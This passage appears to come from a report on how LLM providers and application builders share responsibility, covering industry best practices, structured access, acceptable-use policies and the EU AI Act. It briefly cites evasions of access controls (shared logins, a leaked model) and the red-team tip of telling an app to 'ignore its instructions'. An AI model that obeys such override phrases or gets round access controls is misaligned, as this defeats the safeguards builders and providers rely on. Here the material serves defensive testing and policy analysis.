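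The statement includes no required error rate for filters, no deadline, no outside audit and no penalty for a company that ignores it. At the time, VentureBeat's *What development of LLM best practices from Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs* called the recommendations rather abstract and noted that nobody could enforce them, even against the signatories. It suggested that the companies might be preparing for the European Union's AI Act, which was still in negotiation.

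Outsiders could check whether providers followed a few of the recommendations, such as publishing usage guidelines and lessons on misuse. OpenAI had published its lessons that March. Other recommendations could be checked only in principle. The statement asked providers to hold labelling vendors to "well-specified standards" but specified only one, that labellers should be able to opt out of a task. It set no minimum for pay or counseling, about which Sama's workers and managers later gave TIME very different accounts. Three months after Cohere called for thorough evaluation of models, its terms prohibited customers from accessing its service for benchmarking.

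The companies described the practices as applicable to any organization "developing or deploying" a large language model, but they addressed nearly all of them to providers. A builder would follow the provider's guidelines and read its safety documentation. The statement does not specify whether Galley's programmers must run a filter, or who is responsible if they don't. Builders had to look for that in contracts such as Cohere's, which usually made the builder responsible.

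Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models commented in support of the statement, but none promised to adopt the practices. Google called the statement "a thoughtful step," and Microsoft wrote about the need to keep sharing best practices.

The most pointed comment came from Percy Liang, the Stanford center's director, who commended the companies but wrote that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result. He was referring to a proposal he had published two weeks earlier. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release*, argued that developers should not each decide alone how to release foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build. They wanted a review board with members from companies,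 universities and civil society:

1. A developer announces which models are available for study.
2. A researcher proposes a project, including a plan for its risks.
3. At least three board members review the proposal, one of them from the developer.
4. The board recommends a decision, and the developer makes the final one.

The developer could overrule the board, but other people would know. Norms would build up from these decisions, somewhat as case law does. The proposal is more concrete than anything in the joint statement because it produces decisions that people can examine and criticize. It would not have helped with Galley or AI Dungeon, because Liang and colleagues limited it to research access and left out commercial products.

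### The providers compared

| Provider | Approval before launch | Who runs the filter | Disclosure duty | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mid-2022 | Yes, for each application | The builder calls OpenAI's classifier | Must not mislead people into thinking a human wrote the text | OpenAI, across all applications |
| AI21 | None to join the open beta; manual review of custom models for production scale (August 2021) | Unclear | Yes (start date unclear) | Unclear |
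| Cohere | Yes, for each use (undated guidelines, in some form by September 2022) | No output filter required | Yes (same guidelines) | Cohere may inspect data (September 2022); builders report violations within 24 hours (undated) |
| Microsoft | Invitation (November 2021), then application with a stated use (May 2022) | Microsoft, inside the service (May 2022) | None in the 2021–22 announcements | Microsoft, working with the customer (May 2022) |

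<!-- Note for the editor: S4, the copy of AI21's "Responsible use" page, is neither cited nor drawn on. The researcher's note records that the original was refused as "not to be used" and that this copy needs your clearance first. The details of AI21's guidelines given here come from your brief. If you clear S4, the AI21 passage and its table row can be filled out. -->

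## Arguments over what providers and builders owe

Contracts such as Cohere's made the builder pay if something went wrong, but that didn't settle who ought to be responsible. Some researchers wanted the provider to take more control, and others pointed out that the provider knew little about each application. The European Union has since written its own division of duties into law.

### Control through access

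Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, made the fullest case for putting the provider in charge. Under structured access, people use a model over a controlled connection without getting a copy. The provider sets rules on who can use the model and for what, and prevents people from escaping those rules by copying or retraining the model. Shevlane's main example is GPT-3.

Shevlane's argument starts from the fact that a trained model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use. A developer who publishes the file can hold part of it back, but Shevlane argues that there is no right amount to withhold. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. The chatbot didn't work as released, but anyone who found a substitute for the missing code online could use it however they liked.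 Recipients can also pass a published file on to others.

An API lets people use a model without having a copy of it, so the provider can distinguish between uses in ways that would be hard to build into the model. If OpenAI doesn't want GPT-3 to diagnose illnesses, it can refuse access to anyone who proposes a diagnostic tool. Removing medicine from the training text would also make the model worse for someone writing a hospital drama.

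The provider can also check whether builders keep their promises, because every prompt passes through its API. Shevlane imagines a chatbot that answers only questions about mathematics and whose hidden prompt includes a polite refusal to answer a question about a presidential candidate. If the builder later made the chatbot more open-ended, the provider "in theory could notice". In practice, OpenAI received Project December's prompts for months, but there is no sign that it knew whose site they came from.

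*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from least to most open: fully closed, gradual release, hosted access (where people use a model through the developer's own interface), API access, downloadable and fully open. An API gives the developer control, but outsiders can examine less of the system, and fewer people have a say in it.

Solaiman also warns that people can get around access controls. Approved users can share their logins, which is how Rohrer got GPT-3. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the model itself later, but someone leaked the model after 12 days.

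An obvious worry about structured access is that it gives a lot of power to a company with something to sell. Shevlane replies that governments could set the rules for access, as they do for shops that sell alcohol. An independent organization could also host models from many developers and decide who may use them. He doubts that publishing a model would spread power more evenly anyway. Everyone who downloads it gains the freedom to use it, but nobody gains a say in how others use it, and people who already have authority may benefit most. (An employee can't come in one morning and turn workplace surveillance software on the boss.)

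This is a good argument against treating open release as a cure, but it doesn't make a provider's decisions more accountable. Outside rules might, and neither OpenAI nor Latitude mentions an outside body in its account of their dispute over AI Dungeon. Structured access explains why OpenAI could control its customers, but it does much less to explain why they should have trusted its judgment.

### The builder's knowledge of the setting

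Researchers in language technology disagree about whether professionals should be responsible for later misuse of a system they released publicly. Solaiman reports that only about half of them think so.

One reason to give builders some responsibility is that the same output can be harmless in one product and harmful in another. OpenAI wrote in September 2020 that bias "manifests at the intersection of a system and a deployed context." It promised to continue its research on bias and to work with builders so that they had suitable procedures and people to watch for bad behavior.

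GPT-3 tends to continue most job titles with a male word. If Galley always calls a chef "he," the harm is small, but in a program that helps employers write about job applicants, the same tendency could keep someone from getting a job. OpenAI can measure the tendency, but the builder knows what people will do with the text and whether the users are children, and hears from users when something goes wrong.

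Lewicki, Lee and colleagues (2023) strengthen this argument in *Out of Context*. They argue that fairness depends on context, so it is often incompatible with a "one-size-fits-all" AI service. But they note that customers may lack the expertise, data or resources to develop their own systems. These customers may also struggle to test a model.

Even a simple test takes more work than it seems. Suppose Galley gives one seriously bad reply in 1,000. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, its programmers need *n* test replies such that

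1 − 0.999^*n* = 0.95, which gives *n* ≈ 3,000,

and someone has to read them all. At GPT-3's daily output in March 2021, OpenAI's customers together received 3,000 replies of 100 words about every six seconds. OpenAI had far more text to learn from, although very little of it was about lobsters.

Builders don't have to find every failure, though, if they can design the product so that most can't happen. Galley could replace its text box with a menu of dishes, so nobody could ask the chef for a filthy joke. This is the best reply to the objection that builders lack expertise, because designing this way takes common sense more than knowledge of machine learning. The approach is much less useful for a product like AI Dungeon, which people bought because they could type anything.

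### When nobody can answer for the result

Suppose a subscriber gets advice from Galley to can green beans in boiling water, without a pressure canner, which can cause botulism. OpenAI trained the model on web pages that may have included this advice, but it didn't know Galley's subscribers would ask about canning. Galley's programmers knew subscribers would eat the results, but they didn't know what was in the model's training data. Who should be held responsible for the advice?

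Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, think cases like this are becoming normal. They define accountability as an arrangement in which someone has to explain their conduct to a regulator or other forum that can impose consequences. It works only if the forum questions the right party. Identifying that party was already difficult when many people inside one company had contributed to a program. It is harder with AI services because several companies contribute and each controls only its own part.

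Cobbe and colleagues' most useful idea is the "accountability horizon," the point beyond which a company can't see who else is involved. A company usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little beyond that. Latitude, for example, didn't know that a contractor at Taskup was reading its players' stories. The horizon also undermines risk assessments, because a proper one requires knowing both how a company made the model and how people will use it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases nobody knows enough about both.

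They think this results from unequal bargaining power, not just from complicated technology. A large provider can easily lose any one customer, while the customer's product may not work without the provider. The provider can therefore impose terms that let it change or withdraw the service at any time and disclaim liability for what happens. Software companies tried something similar with licenses in the 1990s, but an API gives the provider more control after the sale than those companies had once a customer had the disk.

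European data protection law offers one way to challenge such terms. It distinguishes a controller, who decides why and how to process personal data, from a processor, who follows the controller's instructions and has fewer duties. Cobbe and Singh (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Service*, argue that AI providers are often joint controllers with their customers for parts of the processing, and that EU law doesn't protect providers from liability for customers' illegal activity. Providers' contracts typically describe them as processors, even where they use customers' data to improve their own services, but the EU's highest court has consistently given the facts more weight than the contract. On this reasoning, OpenAI would have been a controller when it used personal data from API requests to improve its models. Someone would still have had to bring a case or persuade a regulator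 to investigate.

Another answer to the problem of many contributors is strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it wasn't careless. The legal site Jotwell's review of the 2023 paper mentions earlier arguments for this approach. Strict liability would let the subscriber with botulism claim compensation without tracing the source of GPT-3's output about beans.

But lawmakers would still have to choose who pays. If they chose Galley, two programmers might go bankrupt over an error in a model they couldn't inspect. Making OpenAI pay would give it a strong reason to refuse risky applications, much as it did under app review. Cobbe and colleagues accept that a single organization is sometimes the right one to hold to account, but they object to rules that pick the wrong one, because the company that could fix the problem then has no reason to. Their paper deliberately offers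 no concrete scheme for choosing.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) comes closer to one. It proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. In the canning case, OpenAI contributed the false statement and controlled the training. The programmers knew people would act on the advice, and could easily have prevented the harm by blocking the subject or showing instructions that an expert had checked. Both would bear some responsibility, and Galley would probably bear more than it wants to. The criteria are sensible, but a court would need to know how to weigh them when they point to different companies.

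Hidden prompts have made it less clear what providers and builders owe. *Position is Power* (2025) describes chains in which each organization adds instructions to a model and can see only its own. That description is too strong when a builder sends prompts through an API, because the provider receives them. But builders can't necessarily see the provider's instructions, as Willison found with GPT-5. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also describes the evidence on who supplies whom as relatively underdeveloped.

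### Usage policies as private rules

The provider usually writes the rules, regardless of who is responsible for a bad result. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and found 127 different prohibited uses. OpenAI and Cohere each listed 46, Anthropic 69, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates only 6. Nine developers prohibited political content such as campaigning, while Amazon, Google and Meta did not. By then, AI21 had limited its rule against automatic posting to audiences of more than 100 people.

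To compare two policies, Klyman calculated

agreement = (uses that both prohibit + uses that neither prohibits) ÷ 127

Amazon's cloud service sold models from seven of these developers. Anthropic's policy had a similarity score below 0.6 with each of the other six, which means it differed from each on at least 51 uses. A company that resells models from all seven has to enforce several different sets of rules or apply the strictest version of each rule to everyone. The real differences may be smaller, because Klyman counted two prohibitions as the same only if their wording was nearly identical.

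Klyman's main complaint is that developers write these rules without input from users or outside partners. Individuals can't negotiate them, though a large customer may be able to. Klyman thinks the companies mostly want to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks, and notes that more policies explicitly prohibit misinformation (26) than child harm and child sexual abuse material (21). That comparison is weaker than it looks, because all 30 policies prohibit illegal content, which covers most such material.

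The evidence that developers are secretive is stronger. Of 14 developers that had supplied transparency reports, 8 disclosed whether users could appeal enforcement decisions and 7 disclosed whether they explained those decisions. Google reported taking no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Without such information, outsiders can't tell a policy that works from one that a company published to look responsible.

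Klyman also objects to making users responsible for what they can't control. It may be fair to blame someone who spreads material encouraging self-harm, but the same rule covers a person who wants to hurt themselves and turns to a chatbot for help, and penalizing that person is useless.

A company could reasonably reply that it may choose what to sell, and that imperfect rules are better than none. Klyman partly agrees, since businesses tend to comply for fear of legal trouble and most individuals have no interest in making prohibited content. Stricter enforcement could also do harm. None of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from its rules, so people testing a model for weaknesses risked losing their accounts. Bans on drug-related content can also hinder social services that try to make drug use less dangerous.

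Developers could answer much of the criticism of usage policies without enforcing every line, by publishing how often they enforce each rule and letting people appeal. Social media companies already release regular reports on enforcement, though Klyman doesn't think those platforms enforce their rules well. Publishing enforcement figures wouldn't give the public a say in the rules. Anthropic has tried to give the public some say by using a survey of Americans to adjust how one of its models behaved, but Klyman considers such efforts insufficient.

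### The EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, OpenAI is the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, and Galley's programmers are the "providers" of an AI system built on it. A business that only uses a finished system is a "deployer."

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a model's provider to document the model for regulators and give builders enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Klyman notes that this information includes the acceptable use policy, but the Act doesn't require the provider to enforce it. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk," including adversarial testing, reducing those risks and reporting serious incidents.

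The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations for each parameter and token, which for GPT-3 gives

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23,

or about a thirtieth of the threshold. If the Act had applied in 2020, OpenAI would have owed builders documentation, but it would not automatically have had to test GPT-3 for systemic risks or report incidents.

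Builders have most of the duties that depend on how a system is used. Article 50 requires them to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious, and to mark generated text in a way software can detect. If an application falls into a high-risk category, such as ranking job applicants, its builder must also meet rules on risk management, data and human oversight. Article 25 extends those rules to a company that takes a general-purpose system already on the market and gives it a high-risk purpose. The original supplier must then cooperate and share information, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses beforehand, which it could do in its usage policy.

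Cobbe and colleagues had criticized an earlier draft for making companies far down the chain responsible for training and testing they couldn't influence, while the developer might owe nothing. The final Act addresses half of that criticism, because Parliament and the member states added the chapter on general-purpose models, which gives the developer duties. But a builder with a high-risk application is still responsible for a model it can't retrain. The builder may learn from the documentation that a model is unsuitable, but not how to fix it.

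The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules and prohibit AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The prohibition covers systems made for that purpose, and also systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material if their provider hasn't taken reasonable safety measures. The regulation lists possible measures that anyone building on GPT-3 in 2021 would have recognized: filters, usage restrictions, prompt guardrails, abuse detection, cleaner data and training to refuse.

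A deployer breaks this prohibition only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so accidental output isn't a violation. A deployer with a lawful purpose also isn't responsible for safeguards the provider should have installed. This divides responsibility more clearly than anything OpenAI and Latitude had. The prohibition probably wouldn't have covered AI Dungeon's stories, however, because the regulation describes images, video, audio and "similar material."

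These are the main dates, based on the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026:

| Rule | Who has the duty | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation (Article 53) and systemic risk (Article 55) | Model provider | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Mostly the builder | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking generated content (Article 50) | Whoever provides the generating system | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
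| Prohibition on abuse material and non-consensual intimate images (Article 5) | System provider, and deployers who make it on purpose | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment | Mostly the builder | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Mostly the product's maker | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments that introduced the postponement did not suspend any duties that already applied to providers of general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

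The amended Act also divides supervision between the European Commission and national authorities. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. Its AI Office also supervises most applications whose maker belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer, so OpenAI would usually answer to it for ChatGPT. National authorities supervise other companies' applications. If Galley gave its canning advice in Europe, one regulator would be responsible for the application and another for the model, and the two would face an accountability horizon of their own unless they shared information.

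Model providers still lack official technical standards. According to the European Parliament, the Commission hadn't requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026. The Commission points companies to a code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't give them the legal presumption of compliance that following official standards would.

### How OpenAI divides the work now

OpenAI's current safety guide for developers separates what the company does itself from what it asks of builders. OpenAI runs safety classifiers and cybersecurity checks on requests and monitors its models for misaligned behavior. Much of what it asks of builders, such as human review and limits on length, carries over from its list of September 2020. The guide also asks them to:

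- attack their own application before launch, for instance by telling it to ignore its instructions
- require users to log in, and consider asking for a credit card or ID
- offer menus in place of free text where possible, or return existing material that someone has checked
- give users a way to report problems, and have a person read the reports
- explain the model's limitations

In 2020 a reviewer could refuse an application that lacked such safeguards, whereas the guide mostly "recommends" them or describes what builders "should generally" do. Galley's programmers could launch without most of them, but would still have to follow OpenAI's usage policies. Companies whose products serve minors have separate guidance.

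OpenAI also asks developers to report safety problems they notice. It would probably learn about Galley's canning advice this way, because a classifier that looks for abuse would not flag a recipe for green beans.
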